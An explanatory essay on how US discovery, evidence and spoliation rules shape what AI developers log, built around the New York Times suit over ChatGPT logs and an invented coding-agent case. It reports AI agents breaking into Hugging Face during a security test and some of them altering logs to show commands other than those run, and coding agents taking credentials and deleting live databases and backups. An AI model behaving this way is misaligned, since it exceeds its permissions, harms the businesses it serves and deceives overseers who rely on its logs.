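# How the rules of evidence affect what AI developers record

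## What AI developers record and how a lawsuit reaches it

The rules of evidence, in the narrow sense, govern what a judge or jury may consider at a trial. Other rules apply earlier in a lawsuit and determine what each side must keep, what it must hand over to the other and what it may withhold. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) draws a similar distinction between procedural rules, which control access to information, and evidentiary rules, which control whether a party can turn that information into proof. Both sets of rules matter to companies that build AI systems, because those companies record a great deal about what their systems do, and people who believe that an AI system hurt them have begun to sue. NPR counted more than 30 suits over harm to or by chatbot users before September 2026, according to OPB's *New lawsuits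 claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

### Six kinds of record

A record is anything saved in a form that someone can read later, from an automatic log to an email. An AI developer's records fall into six kinds.

Interaction logs hold users' prompts and the model's replies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, generates logs by default when other companies' software calls its models. These logs can include the prompts, the replies and the labels that automatic filters attached to them.

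Developers also record reasoning traces and agent action logs. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by running commands or using other software, and its action log lists those steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of reasoning and actions, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another. Such records can be inaccurate. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had managed, in places and on a small scale, to make the log show a different command from the one it ran.

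Test and red-team results record how the system behaved when the developer tested it, often with a red team of people whose job is to provoke dangerous behaviour. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

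AI developers already use automated monitoring, and people review the alerts it produces. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one case in a letter to a Canadian minister. An automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia.

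Incident investigations are written accounts of what went wrong and why. The study by Wijk and colleagues is a rare public example written by outsiders. OpenAI wrote its own report on the same attack.

The sixth kind is deliberation, meaning the emails, chat messages and minutes in which people argue about what to do. Tumbler Ridge shows why lawyers care so much about these records. According to Michigan Public (2026), victims' families allege that a safety team urged OpenAI's management to notify the authorities and that the leadership chose to deactivate the account instead. In the letter, O'Leary agrees about the alert and the review, but says of the outcome only that the account was found not to meet the company's threshold for referral. Internal messages and the testimony of the people who were there could settle whether anyone argued for calling the police.

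Much of what happens inside an AI system is never recorded. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the model's internal activations, its working memory, and the full text assembled as its input when it acted as the material that is lost first. Developers rarely save these. An investigator also can't rely on running the system again to see what it does, because the same prompt can produce different outputs and the developer may have updated the model since. The logs may therefore be most of the evidence left of what an AI agent did.

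### An invented incident

A made-up case shows the six kinds together. A developer called Corvane sells a coding agent. In February its testers run the agent 200 times on database tasks, and in three runs it deletes tables unrelated to the task. They write up the results, and Corvane releases the agent in March. On 6 April a monitor, a second model that scans what agents do on Corvane's own systems, flags an agent that has wiped an internal database while tidying up. A reviewer marks the alert "known issue, low severity" and closes it. An engineer then suggests in chat that the agent should ask a person before it deletes anything. A product manager replies that customers would find this annoying and postpones the idea until the autumn.

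On 19 May Lindmoor, also a fictional company, which runs appointment software for dental clinics, asks the agent to remove some test bookings. The interaction log contains that request. The reasoning trace contains a line to the effect that the database is probably only a test copy. The action log shows the agent taking an administrator's password from a settings file, deleting the live database and then deleting the backups. Lindmoor's clinics lose two years of bookings. In June Corvane's engineers finish an investigation report and note on its second page that the April alert concerned the same behaviour and that a confirmation step would have prevented both deletions.

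The deletion in the Corvane story closely resembles a real one, though the earlier warnings are invented. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted about 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

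### Four choices about a record

Corvane faced four choices: whether to create a record, whether to analyse it, how long to keep it, and whom to show it to. People who argue about lawsuits and record-keeping often speak as if the only choice were whether to keep records.

Running the monitor was a choice to create records. OpenAI has also chosen to limit what it records through an arrangement it calls Zero Data Retention, which lets approved business customers have their content left out of its monitoring logs.

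A developer may keep logs that nobody reads. According to California, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days into the affair, even though the transcripts that researchers later studied date from those same days. To study them, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A developer with millions of users cannot examine everything it logs, so what it analyses depends on what it decides to look for.

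How long a developer keeps a record depends on the kind of record. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company clears deleted chats in its consumer products from its storage within 30 days. It keeps chats that its automated systems flag as violating its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore erase a conversation and still hold proof, for years afterward, that its software had flagged it.

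A developer may have a short retention period for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days as part of its safety work. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not use the models on those terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had agreed to offer eligible customers zero retention for the time being, and later a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's stated reason for keeping the data was safety, the customers' objection was about privacy, and neither had to do with courts. The new system could still matter in a lawsuit, because a plaintiff who wanted the data might have to get it from the customer.

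The last choice is whom to show the records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but, citing intellectual property, limited them to publishing thirty snippets of raw reasoning. California complains that the company answered its subpoenas (formal legal demands for material) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

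The law affects some of these choices much more than others. A court can order Corvane to hand over the April alert, but if Corvane had not been running a monitor in April, there would have been no alert to hand over.

### Three kinds of claim

Lindmoor would probably sue for breach of contract, and many states would limit a business that has lost only money to a contract claim. Most suits over AI harm are based on other claims, though, and three of those are relevant here.

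Negligence is the claim that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. What Corvane knew in April directly affects what care was reasonable in May.

Product liability is the claim that a product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings. In its strict form, it doesn't matter how careful the seller was, which would make some of Corvane's internal messages less important. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will go that far under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he expects plaintiffs to have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Nearly all of these leave records. But Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when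 a driverless car runs a red light. An agent erasing a customer's backups may be another such event.

Consumer-protection claims allege unfair or deceptive business practices, and they often depend on comparing what a firm told the public with what it did. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control while it was failing to follow its own policies. Plaintiffs would naturally look for evidence of such a discrepancy in a firm's internal records.

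### From complaint to trial

A federal civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury and explains how the defendant caused it (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). Lindmoor can write one from its own records. A business that uses someone else's model typically has its prompts, its logs and the agent's tool calls, but not the model's internals or training data. Lindmoor doesn't know about the February tests or the April alert. Other plaintiffs start with more information because part of the story is already public. For example, O'Leary's letter about Tumbler Ridge came two months before the families filed their complaints in April 2026.

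Corvane may answer the complaint or move to dismiss it, for instance by arguing that it fails to state a claim the law recognises. When deciding such a motion, the judge generally takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so Corvane's internal records have little bearing on the decision. If the case continues, the judge holds a conference and sets a schedule for discovery.

Discovery is the stage in which each side can demand material from the other, within limits of relevance and cost. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas lists the tools as depositions, written questions, requests for documents, inspections and requests for admissions. Lindmoor can now seek all six kinds of record, and people outside Corvane may see the April alert for the first time. In a deposition, Lindmoor's lawyer can show the product manager the chat thread and question the manager about it under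 oath.

Getting that far can be hard. In the cases they studied, Cen and colleagues repeatedly found that the plaintiff could not justify a request without information the developer held, and the developer did not have to provide that information until the plaintiff had justified the request. Lindmoor might ask for every alert about deletions, and Corvane might reply that Lindmoor has given no reason to think there were any others.

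Government lawyers can demand records before they sue. California served its subpoenas on OpenAI before it sued. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve all its records of the attack, including notes that an agent had left for itself. A private defendant can also have a duty to preserve records before any complaint arrives, once it reasonably expects a suit.

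After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that the facts that matter are not in dispute. Test results, alerts and reviews can decide whether the court grants it. If Corvane argues that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, the February runs and the closed alert put that in dispute, and the case continues. Without those records, Corvane might win without a trial.

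At trial, the judge applies the rules of evidence to each item. The chat thread, for example, must satisfy the hearsay rule, which generally excludes an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Lindmoor must then persuade the jury that its version is more likely than not. It would use the interaction and action logs to show what happened on 19 May, and the alert, the review and the chat to show what Corvane knew.

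Most of this may never reach a jury, because the parties can settle at any point and judges encourage them to. Cen and colleagues found that many of the AI cases they examined ended before trial, and that where courts had compelled disclosure, clear flaws in a system's behaviour or design often led to a settlement. A damaging record can therefore be very expensive for a developer once the other side's lawyers have read it, whether or not it would have been admissible.

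Nobody at Corvane was thinking about Lindmoor in April, when the reviewer and the engineer decided what to write. These rules could lead people in their position, and the firms that employ them, to record either more or less about safety. One view is that they will record less, because the closed alert, the chat thread and the June report are most useful to the plaintiff, and a firm that had never run the monitor would have had no alert to hand over. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell engineers to test less, write less and discuss problems by phone. The opposing view, which Axios puts most simply, is that the prospect of paying for harm gives companies a direct financial reason to look for risks and test for them before release. On this view, they need records both to do that and to show a court that they took care, and a court can penalise a firm that destroys what it had a duty to keep.

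## Discovery and the records a court can order produced

Both views assume that the plaintiff's lawyers will get to read what the developer wrote down. In federal court, that depends mainly on Rules 26 and 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and how a judge applies them.

### What a plaintiff can demand

Rule 26(b)(1) lets a party obtain material in discovery if it is relevant to any party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, as a firm's requests for legal advice usually are. The material doesn't have to be admissible at trial. It is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. Corvane's April alert easily meets this test because it bears on what the company knew. Because the rule covers defences as well as claims, records of the agent behaving correctly can also be relevant if Corvane means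 to argue that deletions are rare.

Proportionality is harder to satisfy. The judge must consider six factors: the importance of the issues at stake, the amount of money in dispute, the parties' relative access to the information, their resources, the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues, and whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit. Suppose Lindmoor asks for every session in the past year in which the agent touched a database. Only Corvane has those logs, which favours Lindmoor. But they might cover millions of sessions containing other customers' data, and most would add nothing about the events of 19 May. The judge might limit the request to a sample, or to sessions that ended in a deletion. But someone at Corvane could find the April alert and the chat thread in an afternoon, so a proportionality objection to producing them would fail. The rule doesn't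 weight the six factors, so two sensible judges can reach different answers on the same request.

Rule 34 lets a party request documents and electronic data in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", but it doesn't require the other side to create records. It covers logs that a developer keeps on a cloud provider's servers. Courts disagree about what counts as control. Federal courts in New York generally ask whether the company has the practical ability to get the material, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, asks whether it has a legal right to it. The difference could decide whether a plaintiff has to go to the customer for monitoring data that a developer stores in the customer's cloud account.

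Corvane does not have to volunteer the alert, because Rule 26(a) requires each side to disclose at the start of a case only the documents it may use to support its own position. To get the alert, Lindmoor has to send a request broad enough to cover it, and Corvane normally has 30 days to respond. If Corvane objects, it must say whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Lindmoor can then ask the judge to compel production.

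A judge who orders production can also restrict use of the records through a protective order. A party can get one under Rule 26(c) by showing good cause, and it typically lets only certain people see the material and forbids them to use it outside the case. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had obtained through discovery as a defendant. Protective orders make judges more willing to order production, but they can also keep a rival developer from learning about a flaw that its own agent shares. Some states limit these orders. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, for instance, forbids courts to enter orders that conceal a public hazard.

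### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft is the fullest test so far of how these rules apply to an AI developer's logs. The newspaper sued them in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The federal courts later combined its suit with those of other publishers and authors before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the discovery disputes.

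OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to order OpenAI to produce a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other private details removed by a tool it had built for the purpose. The plaintiffs accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). In October OpenAI changed its position and proposed to run search terms over the 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. The plaintiffs went back to the court the next day.

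OpenAI had a serious privacy argument. OpenAI (2025) told Judge Stein that 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case. If that is right, only about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations in the sample were relevant, and the rest were strangers' private conversations. In an earlier letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, and that a protective order does not justify disclosing irrelevant material.

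That last point is correct but doesn't settle the dispute, because the parties disagreed about whether the other conversations were irrelevant. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. It depends partly on whether ChatGPT serves as a substitute for the articles, and nobody can tell how often it does so from only the conversations that matched the search terms. The search terms also raised a second problem, described in Data Privacy and Security Insider. If one party controls the search tool and the matching rules, the other can't check what the search missed.

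Wang's two-page *Order* of 7 November 2025 directed OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, on the ground that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and the existing protective order would fail to protect its users. It also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a music publishers' suit in California, where the judge had ordered production of an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample unfiltered, so the California judge never had to decide whether to require an unfiltered sample. This was a fair criticism of the comparison, but Wang refused to reconsider in December.

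On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the orders. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that he found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an appeals court decision about wiretaps. Stein distinguished it because the people recorded in that case had not known about it, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". District judges apply this deferential standard to a magistrate judge's discovery orders. The decision is therefore a weaker precedent than the headlines suggested, because another magistrate judge could have accepted the search terms and Stein might have upheld that ruling too.

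In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which dated from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reciting protected text. Some accounts give the number as 78 million, but the order refers to "reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs", as quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) also gives the total as 88 million. With the first sample, the plaintiffs were due 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million they had first requested. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the 88 million as "recently discovered", more than two years after the Times had sued.

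In January 2026 a magistrate judge largely rejected a series of the plaintiffs' requests to widen discovery, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. Wang denied a request by OpenAI and Microsoft for the Times's own logs from an AI tool called ChatExplorer. Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026) reports that checking the 80,000 log entries for privileged material would have taken more than 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. Wang found that the entries were irrelevant to the central issue and that producing them would have been disproportionate. The sample she ordered from OpenAI was 250 times as large, but OpenAI had already removed the personal details with software, while the Times would have needed lawyers to spend about a minute on each entry.

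These rulings give a developer some reason to keep fewer logs. OpenAI kept its conversations for its own purposes, and its opponents could obtain them in bulk because of a defence it chose to raise. Similarly, if Corvane told the jury that its agent almost never deletes the wrong thing, Lindmoor could reasonably ask for a large sample of ordinary sessions to check the rate. The court also relied on the de-identification that OpenAI had spent two and a half months carrying out, which made production easier to order. But a developer without a de-identification tool could be worse off, because its logs might go to the plaintiffs with more of its users' details in them, or it might have to pay people to remove those details by hand.

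### The president's notebook

The March order also covered a much smaller record, a notebook in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote about his work. Susman Godfrey (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs, told Wang in a letter that its clients learned of the notebook only when a court unsealed filings in Elon Musk's separate suit against OpenAI. In one entry Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The plaintiffs wanted the notebook because fair use depends partly on whether a use is commercial.

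OpenAI had never searched its president's notebook for the plaintiffs' case. The company suggested it might be unable to collect the notebook because press reports had called it a personal diary. The plaintiffs answered that a company can hardly lack control over notes its current president makes about his work, particularly after those notes have turned up in another lawsuit. They cited a 2005 decision that rejected a company's claim to have no control over a former employee's journal when the company had not even asked for it. OpenAI also called the request a "severe invasion of privacy" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation*). Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the relevant portions.

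Later rulings mostly went the same way. Rule 30(b)(6) lets one side in a lawsuit question a company through an employee, whom the company must prepare to speak for it. Wang found that OpenAI's witness on Project Giraffe, reportedly its effort to stop models from reciting their training data, was unprepared, and in April she ordered another three and a half hours of questioning. In May she ordered OpenAI to hand over depositions from the Musk case, including those of Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex (2026) quotes her reasoning that the plaintiffs could use them to show that witnesses had changed their accounts. OpenAI produced the transcripts without the exhibits. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Wang gave it until the next afternoon to supply them or face sanctions of $100 a day. In July the news plaintiffs asked for much heavier sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding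 and destroying evidence.

Some of what the plaintiffs obtained has since become public. Once a party relies on a document in a motion that the judge must decide, the public generally has a presumptive right to see it, and a protective order may no longer keep it sealed. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the court released internal messages in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers. Such a statement is especially damaging to a fair use defense. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling by early November.

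Still, the notebook stayed out of the case for two years, even though the plaintiffs had some of the best-funded lawyers in the country and had repeatedly gone to court over personal communications. They found it because someone else was suing the same company. Most people injured by an AI system won't have another lawsuit to help them find such records.

### When the plaintiff can't say what to look for

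Cen and colleagues studied plaintiffs who get much less access. They collected cases about AI and older automated systems, including DNA software, sentencing scores and insurance tools, and catalogued the parties' arguments about access. Some companies and agencies argue that the plaintiff doesn't need the material, or that the system played no real part in the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, for example, the government described its visa-processing software as only a way of displaying information, and the court refused access to the officers' working notes. Other arguments are that production would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or take up engineers' time. Together, these arguments can leave a plaintiff needing information that only the developer holds to justify a request, which Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22".

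Two courts reached opposite decisions on whether a criminal defendant could see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused access, reasoning that the defendant could learn the method from patents and published articles and judge its reliability from existing studies. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof that it worked. The defendant could also point to a similar program, FST, where an audit of the code had exposed a choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. No one could have found that choice from the published method, and the audit was possible only because an earlier court had ordered the code's release.

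*Pickett* was unusual. Cen and colleagues surveyed all 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code and found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. That rate doesn't predict how often an AI developer could keep its records from a civil plaintiff. TrueAllele's evidence usually appears in prosecutions, where the defendant's discovery rights are much narrower than a civil litigant's under Rule 26 and the developer typically isn't a party. Source code is also a trade secret in a way that a closed safety alert is not. Cen and colleagues chose the study's other cases as illustrations, so those cases can't supply a general success rate either. The count does show that judges will often accept a developer's own description of its system in place of access to it.

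Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers usually have and plaintiffs lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs from the system in use, expertise, computing power, and the software infrastructure for running tests. The last three get less attention, but without them a plaintiff may not be able to use the rest. When OpenAI gave the Times access to its training data on special machines, the newspaper's side spent more than 150 hours searching it, lost much of that work when someone deleted it, and then argued that OpenAI should do the searching. The plaintiffs insisted on searching the chat logs themselves. An injured individual who obtained 20 million logs in discovery might have no means of reading them.

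### A proposed test for access

To help judges with such disputes, the authors propose a three-step test. A request passes the first step only if the plaintiff could not prove the claim with what it already has but could with everything the developer has. In the second step, the judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of its claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to developer risk is at least as high as the baseline's. In the third step, the developer may offer a substitute, such as a supervised test in place of source code, if it is equally useful for proving the claim and its ratio is no worse.

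To illustrate the second step with invented figures, suppose the baseline is the chance to run the May version of the agent on a dummy database. This is worth $200,000 to Lindmoor and exposes Corvane to an expected loss of $20,000, a ratio of 10. Six months of deletion alerts might be worth $600,000 against an expected loss of $50,000. That ratio is 12, above the baseline, so the request would pass. A copy of the model might be worth $50 million against an expected loss of $10 million, a ratio of 5, so that request would fail.

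The test's main attraction is that it gives the plaintiff a claim to some access from the start. But Cen and colleagues define benefit as what the plaintiff would have to spend to build an equivalent. If Corvane's model had cost $500 million to train, its ratio would jump to 50, even though a copy of the model would reveal nothing about what Corvane knew in April. They accept that the estimate of benefit may be too high and rely on the third step to correct it. The first step is more troublesome. The judge must decide whether Lindmoor could win with Corvane's files, which requires someone to know what is in them, so the Catch-22 returns in another form. The baseline also suits claims about how a system behaves better than claims about what a company knew, because Lindmoor can reproduce a deletion by running the agent but can't recover a product manager's message that way.

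### Is everything written discoverable?

Litigants don't obtain everything the other side has recorded. The Times did not hand over its ChatExplorer logs, most of the TrueAllele defendants never saw the code, and a record can go unproduced for years because nobody on the other side knows to ask for it. Lawyers still warn employees that everything they write is discoverable, which is sound advice for someone about to type a careless message. Brockman presumably didn't expect a newspaper's lawyers to read his notebook, and nobody at Corvane could count on a chat thread staying private.

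The rules also leave a firm that studies its failures more exposed than one that merely stores the data, which matters for safety. Proportionality protects material that is expensive to produce and only loosely connected to the claim, as most raw logs are. It gives almost no protection to a short document that bears directly on the claim. Corvane's June report is a few pages long, and Lindmoor learns of the April alert from its second page. If Corvane had never written the report, Lindmoor might have had to fight to obtain the alert without knowing that it existed.

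That advantage is smaller if the plaintiff can get the logs in bulk and afford to analyse them. Lindmoor's expert could then find the April deletion without the report, and Corvane would have to explain to a jury why it had the same data but never examined it.

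## Spoliation and the duty to preserve

Lindmoor's expert can find the April deletion in the logs only if Corvane still has them. Companies routinely delete old data, and US law mostly lets them do so until they have reason to expect a lawsuit. After that, they have a duty to preserve evidence relevant to the suit. Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence covered by that duty.

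### When the duty begins

Federal courts unanimously hold that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate litigation, according to Koppel (2013). The best-known ruling on this is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003). Laura Zubulake, a trader at UBS, filed a discrimination charge with a federal agency in August 2001 and sued in February 2002. Judge Shira Scheindlin held that UBS's duty had begun in April 2001, because almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake already thought she might sue. Her supervisor admitted in his deposition that he had thought so, and colleagues had started labelling emails about her as privileged although no lawyer was copied on them. Scheindlin added that the duty does not generally begin just because one or two employees think a colleague might sue.

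Plaintiffs have the same duty, so Lindmoor has to keep its own server logs. The duty can also extend to evidence a plaintiff doesn't control. Mark Silvestri crashed his landlady's Chevrolet into a utility pole, and the airbag did not open. An expert told his lawyer that General Motors needed to see the car, but nobody told General Motors, and the owner's insurer sold the car to a firm that repaired it. When Silvestri sued almost three years after the crash, the court dismissed his case, and the appeals court affirmed. Niemeyer (2001) reasoned in *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp.* that a party who doesn't control the evidence must still warn the other side that it may disappear. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose monitoring data is in a customer's cloud account, if the developer expects a suit and knows the customer is about to delete the data.

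A company meets the duty with a legal hold, an internal order that suspends routine deletion of relevant material. Judge Scheindlin required UBS to keep only what was relevant, especially from the "key players" in the dispute, not "every shred of paper". UBS gave its preservation instructions orally, and some employees deleted emails anyway. More than six backup tapes also went missing.

At an AI developer, an engineer has to stop an automatic deletion job or copy the relevant logs somewhere safe, because a memo telling staff to preserve records won't stop the job. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build controls in advance that can pause deletion by user, region or product line.

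### What a judge can do about lost data

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose current version took effect in December 2015, governs the loss of electronic data. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the rule leaves the duty to preserve such data to earlier court decisions. Under the rule, the judge works through a series of questions.

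1. **Should the party have preserved the data?** If the data disappeared before a suit was foreseeable, the rule provides no remedy.
2. **Did the party take reasonable steps to preserve it?** If it did, the rule provides no remedy even though the data is gone. A company that issued a sensible hold and then lost a server in a flood would be safe.
3. **Can the parties restore or replace it?** If they can, the judge may order them to produce the replacement, but the rule's sanctions don't apply.
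4. **Did the loss prejudice the other side?** If it did, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These might include paying for extra depositions, or letting the lawyers tell the jury what happened to the data.
5. **Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data's use in the lawsuit?** Only if it did may the judge presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

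The presumption in the last step is called an adverse inference. Scheindlin observed that telling a jury to draw one "often ends litigation". In 2003, her court allowed that instruction for ordinary negligence. She still refused it to Zubulake because Zubulake could not show that the missing emails would have helped her, but she made UBS pay to question some witnesses again. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, recounts that several appeals courts also accepted negligence as enough. The new Rule 37(e) ended this practice for electronic data but not for physical evidence. A careless company can therefore get a harsher sanction for losing a car needed as evidence than for losing the only log of what an AI agent did.

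Rule 37(b) lets a judge punish a party for disobeying a discovery order, and federal courts in New York have held that negligence is enough to justify sanctions. If Corvane loses logs that a judge has ordered it to keep, Lindmoor may be able to get a severe sanction without proving what anyone at Corvane intended.

State courts have their own rules. California's statute keeps nearly the same wording as the federal rule had before 2015, which protected a party that lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of its systems. The federal drafting committee, in commentary reprinted by e-Discovery Team, concluded that the old rule had not adequately addressed the problems created by growing volumes of data. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the state's protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable,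 meaning likely and not just possible. After that point, the statute doesn't limit the harshest sanctions to parties that meant to deprive their opponents of evidence. If Corvane lost data through carelessness, it could therefore face harsher sanctions in a California state court than in a federal court.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. Epic Games sued Google over its app store in August 2020, and the Justice Department sued over its search business two months later. Google told the relevant employees to save chats related to the litigation, but it left the 24-hour setting in place and let each employee decide which chats qualified.

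Judge James Donato held a hearing on this practice in Epic's case and ruled in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. At trial that December, he told the jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google. They found for Epic.

Judge Amit Mehta tried the search case without a jury. He ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but he declined to sanction it over the chats because sanctions would not have changed his conclusion on liability. He said he was not condoning Google's conduct and warned that companies that leave preservation to individual employees do so at their own risk.

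The judges disagreed less than the outcomes suggest. Mehta had enough evidence without the chats, so an adverse inference would have added nothing. An inference helps a plaintiff much more in a close case, and a company can't know years ahead whether a case against it will be close. Google got into trouble because it kept the 24-hour setting after it had a duty to preserve, though neither judge treated the setting as unlawful in itself.

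### OpenAI's deleted conversations

OpenAI had a better excuse than Google because its users wanted many of the deletions. When someone deleted a ChatGPT conversation or used a temporary chat, OpenAI erased it within 30 days. It deleted prompts and replies from other companies' software after 30 days.

The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024, a month after suing, to remind it to preserve its models' output. A year later, Judge Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order, and the plaintiffs had given her reason to think it was deleting many chats. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even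 where privacy laws might require deletion.

In its objection to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order rested on the plaintiffs' guess that people who use ChatGPT to read articles for free are more likely to delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI said the plaintiffs had no evidence for this and that compliance would take months of engineering. It was right that the deleted chats mattered mainly if they differed from the tens of billions it had kept, but nobody could check for a difference once they were erased. Wang had already refused to reconsider the order, reasoning that it was too early to judge proportionality, and Stein rejected the objection in June.

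The order did not affect customers with Zero Data Retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their data. Willison quotes the company's statement explaining this in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

The two sides later negotiated an end to the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, let OpenAI resume deletion as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the plaintiffs had chosen. The agreement did not change either side's obligations under Rule 37(e), so OpenAI could still face sanctions for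 earlier deletions.

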